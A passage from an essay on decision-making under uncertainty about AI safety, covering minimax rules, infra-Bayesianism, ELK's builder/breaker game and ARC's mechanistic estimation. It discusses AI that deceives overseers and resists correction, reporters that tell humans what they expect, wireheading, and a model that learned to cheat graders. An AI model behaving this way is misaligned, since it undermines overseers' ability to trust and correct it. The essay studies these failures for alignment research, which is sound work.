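| | Regret if benign | Regret if harmful | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy | 85 | 90 | 90 |
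| Hold back | 95 | 0 | 95 |
| Deploy more widely | 0 | 190 | 190 |

If she can't randomise, she should now switch from holding back to deploying, even though she rejects the new option and has learned nothing new about the program.

### Using a set of probabilities

Both rules assume complete ignorance of the probabilities. People are more often partly ignorant, and Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, give a rule for that case. They start from a thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. Urn A holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones. Urn B also holds 100 balls, each red or black, but in an unknown proportion. A person who draws a ball of the colour she has bet on wins $100.

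Many people don't mind which colour they bet on but would rather bet on urn A than on urn B. No single probability distribution can explain this. If they prefer black from A to black from B, the probability of black in urn B must be below 1/2. By the same reasoning, the probability of red must also be below 1/2, but the two probabilities have to add up to 1.

Gilboa and Schmeidler's explanation is that people know too little about urn B to form one prior, so they consider a set C of priors and judge each bet by its lowest expected utility over the set. If the share of black balls in urn B could be anything from 0.3 to 0.7, a bet on either colour there has a worst expected value of $30, while a bet on urn A is worth $50. Applied to losses, the rule is to choose the action with the smallest value of

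max E_P[loss], over all P in C

If C contains every distribution, this is Wald's minimax rule. If it contains only one, it is ordinary expected loss.

Gilboa and Schmeidler also prove that someone's preferences follow this rule, for some utility function and some closed, convex set of priors, exactly when those preferences meet certain conditions. One is uncertainty aversion, which requires that if someone is indifferent between two options, she likes a mixture of them at least as much. A person who tosses a fair coin to decide which colour to bet on in urn B wins with probability 1/2 whatever the urn contains, so the mixture is worth $50 even though each bet alone is worth $30. Another condition is that mixing two options with the same sure thing never reverses the preference between them. The rest are more familiar, such as that preferences are complete and transitive.

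In the deployment example, the developer deploys only if every probability of harm in her set is below 10%. If the set runs from 1% to 8%, the worst expected loss from deploying is 8, so she deploys. If it runs from 2% to 30%, the worst expected loss is 30, so she does not deploy.

*Objective and Subjective Rationality* calls a choice objectively rational if its expected utility is at least as high as the alternative's under every prior in the set, and subjectively rational if its minimum expected utility across the set is at least as high. When the set runs from 1% to 8%, deploying has the higher expected utility under every prior. When it runs from 2% to 30%, deploying is better under some priors and holding back is better under others. The case for holding back then depends on judging by the minimum, so another person could accept the same set and deploy.

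| Rule | What the chooser must specify | Choice in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | One probability of harm | Hold back if it is above 10% |
| Minimax | Which programs are possible | Hold back |
| Minimax regret | Which programs are possible | Deploy with probability 0.1 |
| Maxmin over a set | A set of probabilities of harm | Deploy only if all are below 10% |

All four also need the losses, and the choice can depend on those as much as on the rule.

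### The prior an adversary would choose

Suppose an adversary must announce a probability of harm, and the developer then takes whichever action has the smaller expected loss. In Wald's theory, the least favourable prior is the probability that makes her expected loss largest. Wald shows that, under fairly mild conditions, a minimax solution is also the best response to a least favourable prior, so a developer who uses minimax acts just like someone who forecasts harm with that probability.

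For the deployment losses, the developer's expected loss is the smaller of 100p and 10. It rises until p reaches 10% and then stays at 10, so every prior from 10% upwards is least favourable, whether it puts the probability of harm at 11%, 50% or 100%. The adversary gains nothing by raising p above 10%, because the developer then holds back and loses 10 regardless.

The developer's lowest achievable expected regret is the smaller of 90p and 10(1 − p), which has a single peak of 9 at p = 10%. An adversary trying to cause as much regret as possible would therefore supply a benign program nine times in ten. A program that was certain to be harmful would cause no regret, because the developer would rightly hold it back. So someone told to "act as if facing an adversary" can't work out what to expect from him without knowing what he wants to maximise.

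Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, study the same kind of game for many different losses. One of them is logarithmic loss, which measures how bad a forecast was. A forecaster gives each outcome x a probability q(x), Nature reveals the outcome, and the forecaster loses −log q(x). If the outcomes really follow a distribution P, the best forecast is P itself, and its expected loss is the entropy H(P). For a closed, convex set Γ of candidate distributions, and under very general conditions,

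max over P in Γ of min over q of E_P[−log q(x)] = min over q of max over P in Γ of E_P[−log q(x)]

The left-hand side is the largest entropy of any distribution in Γ. The right-hand side is the smallest worst-case expected loss that a forecaster can guarantee. The same distribution achieves both, so the maximum entropy distribution, which Jaynes defended as a way to represent what we know, is also the best forecast against an adversary who chooses from Γ.

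Suppose there are two possible programs and Γ contains every distribution over them. A 50/50 forecast loses 1 bit whichever program turns up. A forecast of 90% for one program loses only 0.15 bits if that program turns up, but 3.32 bits if the other does. The adversary would choose the program given 10%, so the 50/50 forecast has the smallest worst-case loss. The principle of indifference and the minimax rule give the same forecast here, although they seem to reflect opposite attitudes to ignorance.

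However, they agree because log loss penalises overconfidence equally in either direction, whereas the deployment losses are very different for the two mistakes. Under those losses, 50/50 is one of many least favourable priors, and under regret it isn't one. The choice of action can differ too. If holding back meant a loss of 60, someone with a 50/50 forecast would deploy, since the expected loss from deploying is 50, but someone following the minimax rule would still hold back, since the worst-case loss from deploying is 100.

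Grünwald and Dawid define the generalised entropy of a distribution P, for any loss, as the lowest expected loss achievable when the distribution is P. For deployment this is the smaller of 100p and 10, and maximising it gives the least favourable priors again. They don't claim this shows that anyone should maximise entropy or follow a minimax rule. They describe themselves as neutral and warn that all minimax approaches have problems.

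So far, treating the unknown as an adversary has either led to the same advice as a modest forecast or ignored information the developer could have used. In one other situation, it gives no useful advice.

### When every method could fail

A developer may have to choose between training methods as well as decide whether to deploy. Experiments with poisoned networks suggest that large networks can usually fit their data in some disastrous way, so suppose that either of two methods could produce a catastrophic program with a loss of 1,000. Method B costs slightly more than method A but produces the catastrophic program much less often.

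| | Extra cost | Chance of catastrophe | Expected loss | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0 | 10% | 100 | 1,000 |
| Method B | 1 | 0.1% | 2 | 1,001 |

The worst-case losses are almost the same, but the more dangerous method has a slightly smaller one because it uses fewer resources. Comparing worst cases likewise counts against any safety measure that makes catastrophe rarer without making it impossible.

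Minimax regret hardly improves on this. If A would have failed and B would not, choosing A has a regret of 999. If B would have failed and A would not, choosing B has a regret of 1,001. To minimize the maximum expected regret, the developer therefore chooses B with a probability of 49.95%. These are almost even odds, although the methods' chances of catastrophe differ by a factor of 100.

If she could also abandon the project at a loss of 10, minimax would require her to do so for any possible method, as long as one catastrophic program still fitted the data. Some people think that nobody should build such systems, and they could be right. But they would need a better argument than this one, which would rule out even a method with a one in a trillion chance of catastrophe. And if she is going to train something anyway, minimax can't help her do it more safely.

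This seems decisive against applying the minimax rule to the whole set of programs that fit the training data. Under that rule, a method can still score better if it removes the catastrophic programs from the set, for example by adding training data that they fail to fit, but not if it only makes them less likely.

### Letting evidence shrink the set

A defender of worst-case rules can reply that the developer should consider only the selection distributions that her evidence leaves open. This is Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule with a separate set of distributions for each training method. The worst case is then the worst Q in the set, which can differ between methods.

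Suppose that the developer trains with one method repeatedly and can recognise harmful programs when she sees them. She discards any chance of harm that would have made her record less than 5% likely. If the chance were 10%, the probability of 29 clean runs in a row would be

0.9²⁹ ≈ 4.7%

So 29 clean runs are enough to rule out any chance of catastrophe of 10% or more, and in the original example she can deploy. In the choice between methods, suppose A has had 29 clean runs and B 299. The highest remaining chances of catastrophe are about 9.8% for A and 1% for B, and the worst expected losses are about 98 and 11, so the rule now ranks B ahead of A.

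However, it ranks them partly by how often people have tried them, so a new method with no record keeps its full worst case of 1,000, even if it is safer than both. The number of runs needed also grows with the stakes. If a harmful program caused a loss of a million and holding back still caused a loss of 10, the developer would have to rule out any chance of a harmful program above one in 100,000. That would take about 300,000 clean runs, and nobody trains a large model that many times. She would also need to recognise a harmful program, which is hard if the program behaves well whenever someone checks. For catastrophic losses, the evidence would have to come mainly from an understanding of how training works.

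### Murphy

Infra-Bayesianism is an attempt to build this kind of partial ignorance into a theory of learning. *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* describes it as a mathematical framework for studying artificial learning and intelligence that grew out of Vanessa Kosoy's research agenda. An ordinary Bayesian learner assigns probabilities to complete descriptions of its environment. If the environment is more complicated than the learner, and perhaps contains it, none of the descriptions the learner can work with will be true.

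An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can be incomplete. For example, it might fix every second digit of a sequence at 0 and leave the others open. It then corresponds to the set of all distributions that fit this description. The learner scores a plan by its lowest expected utility over the set. Researchers call whatever picks the worst distribution Murphy, but they don't believe anything in the environment does this. Murphy is a name for the minimum in the formula. Using the minimum represents Knightian uncertainty and guarantees that, if the true environment fits the hypothesis, the plan's expected utility is at least its score.

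What Murphy may choose matters a great deal. Suppose the learner must predict tosses of a coin. If Murphy picks the coin's bias once, at the start, the learner can discover it from the tosses and predict well. If Murphy can pick a new bias for every toss, the past tosses are useless. Likewise, the 29 clean runs count as evidence only if the chance of harm stays the same from run to run, and Smithson's sceptic doubts that it does.

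Updating also takes care. Suppose one distribution in the set gave an observation a probability of 50% and another gave it 1%. If the learner updates each separately and then goes back to being completely unsure between them, it ignores that the first predicted the observation 50 times better. Infra-Bayesian updating keeps this information by scaling each distribution by the probability it gave the observation. It also keeps a record of what the learner would have gained if it had observed something else. Otherwise, a plan that had the best worst case at the beginning might no longer look best when it is time to carry it out.

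The framework also has a partial answer to the problem of ranking training methods. A learner can assign ordinary probabilities to several hypotheses and leave only the choice within each one to Murphy. Suppose the developer gives 95% to the chances in the table of methods and 5% to a hypothesis under which anything could happen. The scores are:

- Method A: 0.95 × 100 + 0.05 × 1,000 = 145
- Method B: 0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 1,001 = 51.95

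The second hypothesis adds about 50 to both, so it hardly affects the comparison, and B is much better. In general, if the outcome under a hypothesis is equally bad whatever one does, that hypothesis doesn't affect the decision.

The "anything could happen" hypothesis affects the decision if one of the options offers protection. If abandoning the project means a loss of 10, the developer should abandon it rather than use method B, unless she gives the hypothesis a probability below about 0.8%. Whether she goes ahead then depends almost entirely on that probability, which the framework doesn't provide.

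### Who decides what is possible?

Every version of the reply has this gap. Wald wrote that the class Ω "is to be regarded as a datum of the decision problem", so his theory begins after someone has chosen Ω. Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem derives the set of priors from a person's preferences. This shows that the person's choices are consistent, but it can't show that the set fits the evidence, since someone with a recklessly narrow set could satisfy all the theorem's conditions.

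People often disagree only about which set of probabilities to use. A developer who thinks the chance of harm is at most 8% will deploy, and a critic who thinks it could be 12% will want her to hold back, even if they follow the same rule and agree about every loss. If the developer calls the uncertainty Knightian, she still needs a forecast, but she has to defend only an upper limit and doesn't have to say which probability below 10% is correct.

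The developer could avoid arguing about the set by including everyone's opinion. Suppose three advisers put the probability of harm at 1%, 5% and 20%. The worst expected loss from deploying is then 20, so the developer holds back, although two of the three would deploy. This gives the most pessimistic adviser a veto, and adding a fourth can only make the worst case worse or leave it unchanged. If the developer leaves an adviser out, she needs a reason to think that adviser is wrong, which again requires evidence about training.

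The developer usually knows the most about how she trained the program, but she also has the most to gain from a narrow set of distributions. So it seems reasonable to expect her to show why she has excluded the worrying ones, and to let people with no stake in the deployment check her reasons. For a limit of 10%, she might be able to show them 29 clean runs and explain why the next program will come from the same process, but for a limit of one in 100,000 she would need a theory of inductive bias that nobody has yet.

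## Why study the worst program without expecting it?

Without a theory of inductive bias, researchers can still look for training methods that would be safe whatever that theory turned out to be. In 2021, Paul Christiano noted that most ideas for avoiding misalignment depend on what neural networks learn and how that changes as they grow. He wanted methods that don't depend on such facts, at least for the failure that worries him most, an AI that strategically deceives people and resists correction. He calls such an AI egregiously misaligned.

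He alternates between thinking of an algorithm for training an AI and trying to tell a plausible story in which the algorithm produces an egregiously misaligned system. If he finds such a story, he revises the algorithm or drops it. He also rejects algorithms that aren't competitive, meaning that the resulting AI would cost much more or do much less than one trained without the safety measures.

Christiano thinks this harder problem may be easier to work on, for three reasons. Thinking of one way an algorithm could fail is often quicker than finding out how it behaves in practice. An algorithm that has to work in every case also has to work in simple, extreme ones, which are easier to reason about. And if people can't find a case where an algorithm fails, it has a good chance of working on future systems that nobody can yet describe. Christiano and colleagues add that a strategy that works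 for human-level AI might stop working soon afterwards, with little warning and little time to replace it.

He put the chance of finding a strategy with no plausible failure story at 25–50%. This was not an estimate of how likely AI is to be safe. He expected the case for such a strategy to rest on convincing arguments and some years of failed attempts to break it, rather than a proof, and he expected much more practical work to follow. He also thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that theory would produce no big insights and only experiments would matter, so he wanted people to work on theory and experiments at the same time. If the search failed, he hoped it would at least turn up a simple case in which misalignment seems inevitable.

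One of Christiano's stories shows how much checking is involved. A network predicts video by simulating the world atom by atom and reading the images off the simulation, without representing people or cameras. The proposed algorithm searches for a description of the world that humans can understand and use to predict the same video. Facts about people would lengthen the description without improving the predictions, so the search leaves them out, and the humans can't tell whether anyone is safe. He then noticed that the story was inconsistent, because a computer can't simulate every atom of a world that contains it. But a network could still use concepts that are lower-level than ours, or merely alien to us. That version causes the same problem and has no obvious contradiction, so he went back to revising the algorithm.

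### Builder and breaker

The ELK report turns this method into a game. One player, the builder, proposes ways to train the SmartVault's reporter, and the other, the breaker, looks for ways they could fail. Christiano and colleagues describe a round as follows:

1. The builder proposes a training strategy.
2. The breaker describes a test case, including how the predictor and the humans reason.
3. The builder describes the reporter that the strategy should produce in that case.
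4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that it might produce instead.
5. The builder can argue that the scenario is implausible, either by asking for details and finding an inconsistency, or by showing that training would produce the good reporter after all.

If the builder wins the argument, the breaker has to find another test case. Otherwise, the builder needs a new strategy. To avoid borderline cases, the breaker has to describe a reporter that understands the question and gives an unambiguously wrong answer even though it knows the answer is wrong.

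Training on easy questions lost to the human simulator. The builder then tried three ways of improving the data:

| Builder's proposal | Why it might help | Breaker's reply |
|---|---|---|
| A trusted person tampers with the vault and labels the result | Observers would miss tricks that the operator planned | A reporter could reason more thoroughly than any observer and catch human tricks, but still miss tricks based on facts that no human knows |
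| AI assistants teach the operator new science | The operator could use facts that people don't yet know | Gradient descent may learn some facts more cheaply than people can learn them through science |
| People adopt the most predictive model of the world that a search can find | They would then know about as much as the predictor | The best model might not contain diamonds or robbers, so people couldn't use it to label anything except the video |

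Christiano and colleagues concluded that, in the worst case, better data would not be enough. The builder would also have to supply an inductive bias that makes training prefer the honest reporter when both reporters fit the data equally well.

### How improbable can a counterexample be?

In *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, interprets the worst-case version of the game as allowing any counterexample, "no matter how improbable". That rule seems to conflict with the builder's right to call a scenario implausible.

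The conflict mostly disappears if "implausible" means incoherent rather than unlikely. Christiano and colleagues defend their test case by saying it is neither logically inconsistent nor physically impossible. Christiano similarly calls a story plausible if someone could fill in the details without contradicting anything he knows. A builder can therefore rule out a story by finding a contradiction, as Christiano did with the atoms, but not by pointing out that it has only a 1% chance of coming true.

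The builder can also argue that training would produce the good reporter after all, and this makes the breaker weaker than an adversary who picks the program directly. Let s be a training strategy, let w stand for the unknown facts about how networks learn and represent things, and let T(s, w) be the program that results. There are then two different worst-case requirements:

- Every fitting program is safe: max h(f) ≤ t, over all f in V
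- The strategy is safe whatever the facts: max h(T(s, w)) ≤ t, over all coherent w

In the game, the breaker chooses w rather than f. A preference for one fitting program over another can't help with the requirement on V, since both programs still fit. But it can satisfy the requirement on w if it leads training to the honest reporter in every coherent world. So the builder could sensibly propose a penalty on complexity, and the breaker had to answer with a predictor for which honesty is more complicated. For the same reason, the game avoids the worst problem with the minimax rule, under which making a bad program less likely didn't count unless the program became impossible.

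The breaker still has the advantage when nobody knows what T(s, w) is, which was enough to defeat training on easy questions.

Which worlds count as coherent also depends on judgement. A newsletter reviewer of Christiano's method said he could tell the same story about any algorithm: its designers overlooked some circumstance, the network learned a rule that fails there, and then the circumstance arose. He didn't see what would disqualify this story. Christiano answered that he would ask for details, such as what the rule is and why it would lead the system to kill anyone, but he agreed that deciding when to stop asking takes discretion. When he gets stuck, he may also add an assumption about the world and discard the stories that violate it. Two careful people could therefore apply the method to the same algorithm and disagree about whether it fails.

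Demski points out that the game also works with probabilities. Suppose the builder's plan relies on at least one coin toss landing heads, and the breaker objects that they could all land tails. With ten tosses the chance of this is 1 in 1,024, which might be too high if failure would be catastrophic. With a billion tosses it is about 1 in 10^301,000,000, and the builder can ignore it. Demski adds that an improbable counterexample can still suggest many others like it, which may together be too probable to dismiss.

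Demski also describes how the breaker's objections get mistaken for forecasts. Alignment researchers often discuss wireheading, in which a system seizes control of its own reward signal, and readers could easily conclude that the researchers confidently expect it. In his view, their point is that rewards can't rule out a system that cares about the reward itself. If somebody proposed a plan that depended on systems wireheading, the breaker would ask what happens if they don't.

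### Replying to "that's far-fetched"

In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, Buck Shlegeris lists several reasons for assuming the worst, and most of them require different replies to someone who finds the scenario far-fetched.

| Reason for assuming the worst | Reply |
|---|---|
| Something is searching for harmful options | Such an action would be unusual, but a powerful search is likely to find it |
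| Most of the available options are bad | It isn't far-fetched, and we should discuss what the distribution looks like |
| The solution should be as general as possible | Maybe so, but a solution to this case will probably work in easier ones too |
| Effort makes the most difference in bad scenarios | Maybe so, but that is where our work can help most |
| Many unlikely things could each go wrong | This one probably won't happen, but it's still worth preventing |

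People who think they face an opponent, or that most options are bad, deny that the outcome is far-fetched. The other replies concede the point. (Shlegeris also credits Ryan Greenblatt with a more general reason, that people tend to be too optimistic about their plans, but he doesn't give a reply to go with it.)

Christiano's method relies mainly on generality, as cryptographers do when they assume an eavesdropper. Even a cryptographer who finds no secure scheme under that assumption learns that people need some other way to keep eavesdroppers out. But this defense of the method works only as long as the person giving it isn't convinced that the pessimistic assumption makes the problem impossible.

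The argument about where effort makes the most difference doesn't always favour pessimism. Shlegeris supposes that the chance of success is a logistic function of progress minus difficulty:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(progress − difficulty))

A little more progress then raises p at a rate of p(1 − p). This is 0.25 when p is 50% but only about 0.01 when p is 1% or 99%, so the same work does about 25 times as much good at even odds. Somebody who thinks the chance of disaster is 10% should therefore pay special attention to situations that are worse than she expects. Somebody who thinks it is 90% should concentrate on situations that are better than he expects. (A full calculation would also weight each situation by its probability.)

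### Turner's objection

Alex Turner, also an alignment researcher, objected in the comments on *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* that the game encourages people to assume one speculative danger after another. In his view, they then explore a tiny, contorted part of the space of possible solutions and lose touch with the actual problem.

Turner's example is a network that first learns by predicting and imitating data, and then gets rewards for approaching diamonds but not other objects. A breaker would say that the network might come to care about the reward instead of diamonds. Turner conjectures that the network won't have a detailed model of its own training at the start. If the early rewards strengthen the part that recognises diamonds, that part will soon make the network do well, and later training will do little to reinforce a part that models the reward.

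Whether this is right depends on inductive biases and details of the training. Turner thinks researchers could reduce the uncertainty now by looking inside an imitation-trained network for the concepts that drive its decisions, then seeing how training with rewards connects these concepts to its behaviour. He complained that breakers' arguments often lead people to conclude that basic reinforcement learning obviously won't work, instead of asking which settings would make it work.

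Demski replied that the builder can make this argument and, if it rests on a testable assumption, can test that assumption next. He thinks of the game as a search through many proposals, in which a counterexample makes a proposal look less promising but doesn't rule out returning to it later. Turner conceded that he was criticising the game as he remembered people playing it rather than its ideal form.

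They still disagreed about what experiments can show. Demski doesn't see how to generalise with much confidence from today's networks to highly capable ones. He compared this to guessing what lies beyond the next hill by looking only at this side. He thinks a large enough network might, by chance, contain both a subnetwork that cares about diamonds and one that already models the training process. The training signal would then have to distinguish between them.

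Turner expects early training to build on simple features, such as edge detectors, rather than an elaborate model of training. He accepts that the network may eventually model its training, but thinks its earlier learning will have influenced its goals by then. He also thinks Demski's argument proves too much, because it would imply that no loss function is safe. One could say of any loss function, even a perfect one, that some subnetwork might have the goal of achieving a low loss.

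Demski would consider the problem of deceptive systems basically solved if there were a simplicity measure that could be trusted to exclude systems that model their own training, and that was compatible with researchers' other requirements. But he doubts that program length or circuit size would work, because the simplest program that fits a lot of data from our universe may well model the universe. He expects safe training to need a loss that depends on what happens inside the network as well as on its outputs.

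Turner seems right that a story about how training could fail is a poor reason to skip an easy experiment. One such experiment found the CoinRun repair, which a worst-case analysis would have ruled out. In terms of T(s, w), experiments eliminate some possible values of w. Demski doubts whether a value eliminated for today's networks stays eliminated for much larger ones, and neither he nor Turner had evidence that could settle this. Anthropic's Hacker-Opus did come to care about satisfying graders, as a breaker might have suggested. But its training rewarded cheating, while Turner's example assumes that the rewards are correct.

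### Giving up on the worst case

When readers of the ELK report asked how its ideas might combine in practice, Christiano said that without the worst-case requirement he would reason in a much messier way, rely more on evidence, and concentrate on designing experiments. He didn't think his paper-based method was well suited to judging which techniques would help in practice. It was mostly useful for finding algorithms to try and difficulties to look out for.

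He would also use many techniques together. Training a reporter may take little compute compared with training the predictor, so developers could train many reporters in different ways and check whether any of them reports tampering. If ten reporters each had an independent 50% chance of being a human simulator, the chance that all ten were would be 1 in 1,024. This doesn't help in a worst-case analysis, because all ten could be human simulators. The actual benefit depends on how correlated their failures are. If the same inductive bias affects every run, ten reporters may be hardly better than one, so it is important that the techniques fail for different reasons. The plan also assumes that nobody has trained the reporters to be alarming, since some would then report tampering that hadn't happened.

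ARC has since changed direction. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025) recounts an earlier impression that ELK was philosophically sensible but hard to translate into experiments on current models. By the time of the visit, ARC had organised its work around what it calls the matching sampling principle. Eric Neyman introduces the principle in ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) as part of an attempt to understand networks' outputs better than random sampling can.

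Sampling means running a network on random inputs and counting the outcomes. If the network fails on one input in a billion, a million samples have only about a 0.1% chance of including a failure. ARC wants to estimate the failure rate from the network's weights instead, without having to observe a failure. Mike Winer's 2026 account of ARC's research, which he says represents only his own view, gives the average-case version of the principle: for any architecture and degree of precision, there is a mechanistic estimator that performs at least as well as sampling, averaged over random instances of the architecture.

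Winer admits that "mechanistic" has no clear definition, but the main idea is never to assume that behaviour you haven't seen resembles behaviour you have. He illustrates it with the whole numbers up to 2³⁰, scoring each as +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. Suppose someone checks 1,000 of them and finds 520 even and 480 odd, for a total score of 40. Sampling would estimate the average score of all the numbers as 40/1,000, or 0.04. A mechanistic estimator might assume that the two cases are equally common and that one number's score gives no information about the others. It would then correct only for the numbers checked, giving 40/2³⁰, or about 0.00000004. That estimate could be badly wrong if the assumption is false, but ARC hopes that there would then be a reason that people could find and supply to the estimator.

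ARC has an estimator for the average output of a simple kind of neural network over random inputs. It works by calculating how the distribution of values changes from layer to layer. It needs less computation than sampling to reach a given accuracy, but that accuracy is averaged over networks with random weights. The estimator could do badly on a particular network, and training produces networks that are far from random.

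ARC hopes to bridge this gap by describing the structure that training adds and giving the estimator that description as advice. A trained network may be very unusual among all possible networks, but typical of the much smaller group that shares its structure. Winer calls this turning worst-case instances into average-case ones. He says ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this kind, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

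Most cryptographers believe a program can be obfuscated so thoroughly that no observer with realistic computing power could learn anything from the code except its input-output behaviour. If someone could do this to a network's weights, analysing the finished network would be hopeless in the worst case. Part of ARC's plan is therefore to watch the training process and record each piece of structure as it appears. The obfuscation argument doesn't rule this out, because it assumes an observer who sees only the finished code. It also doesn't show that ordinary training hides a network's workings this well.

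Winer still wants safeguards against an adversary in some places. The plan ends with training the network to reduce its estimated chance of causing a catastrophe, so the estimator has to be hard to fool. He also doesn't trust samples of the network's behaviour, because gradient descent has optimised the network to look good to us and may have optimised it to fool us. But he is happy to use samples to learn about the inputs people send, such as how often they want help with homework, because nothing has optimised those inputs to mislead anyone unless somebody has poisoned the data.

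So far the results mostly concern random problems. The problems in *mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* have random parameters, not learned or worst-case ones. In *Competing with sampling*, Neyman says he expects ARC's algorithms to do substantially better on trained networks than the worst-case bounds it will be able to prove. ARC has started a public contest with AIcrowd, a company that hosts such competitions, to improve its estimators for random networks. One contestant reports in *Variance reduction beats closure refinement* that he began with an analytic estimator and ended with a sampling method that scored 23 times better. His analytic estimator was only as accurate as an example the organisers supplied, so his result is weak evidence about ARC's best methods, but it suggests that sampling is hard to beat even on random networks.

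Christiano, now ARC's executive director, gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. He thinks it very likely that good explanations of networks' behaviour exist, but puts the chance that finding them will be practical at less than 50%. He also sees a 20–30% chance that existing alignment methods fail before AI becomes broadly superhuman, and describes ARC's work as a backup plan for that case. The 10% isn't directly comparable with his 2021 estimate, which had no deadline and was about finding a strategy that seems sound in theory.

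### When nothing survives the breaker

The method is much more likely to reject a good strategy than to accept a bad one. Suppose researchers have 100 training strategies. Thirty would work on the networks people will actually train, but only two of those would work in every coherent world. A perfect breaker rejects 98 strategies, including 28 that would have worked. This does little harm if the remaining two are practical to use. But if none of the 100 works in every world, the breaker rejects them all, and a researcher who treats this result as final discards 30 good strategies.

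In these terms, the impossibility theorem by Friedl, Ward and colleagues means that every training strategy s based only on feedback about behaviour fails in some possible w. Real networks have only one w, and a given s may work in it. The theorem still justifies giving up the search for a guarantee from behaviour alone, which could prevent a lot of wasted work.

A counterexample can also suggest experiments, which is one reason Christiano and colleagues think the research is worthwhile even if the worst case is unsolvable. For example, the breaker's case against the complexity penalty depends on how fast honest translation gets more complicated as the predictor grows, and researchers could try to measure this in increasingly large networks. If translation stayed far simpler than simulating a human, the penalty might be good enough for networks of that kind, although Demski would ask why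 the trend should continue.

Working on paper is most useful when the systems don't exist yet or would hide their failures, because experiments are then less able to replace it. It is also useful when the counterexample shows that the loss itself favours the bad program. For example, the breaker can show that labels from people who have been fooled favour the human simulator, without inventing a far-fetched world. Developers can act on that before training anything by checking how often their labellers get fooled.
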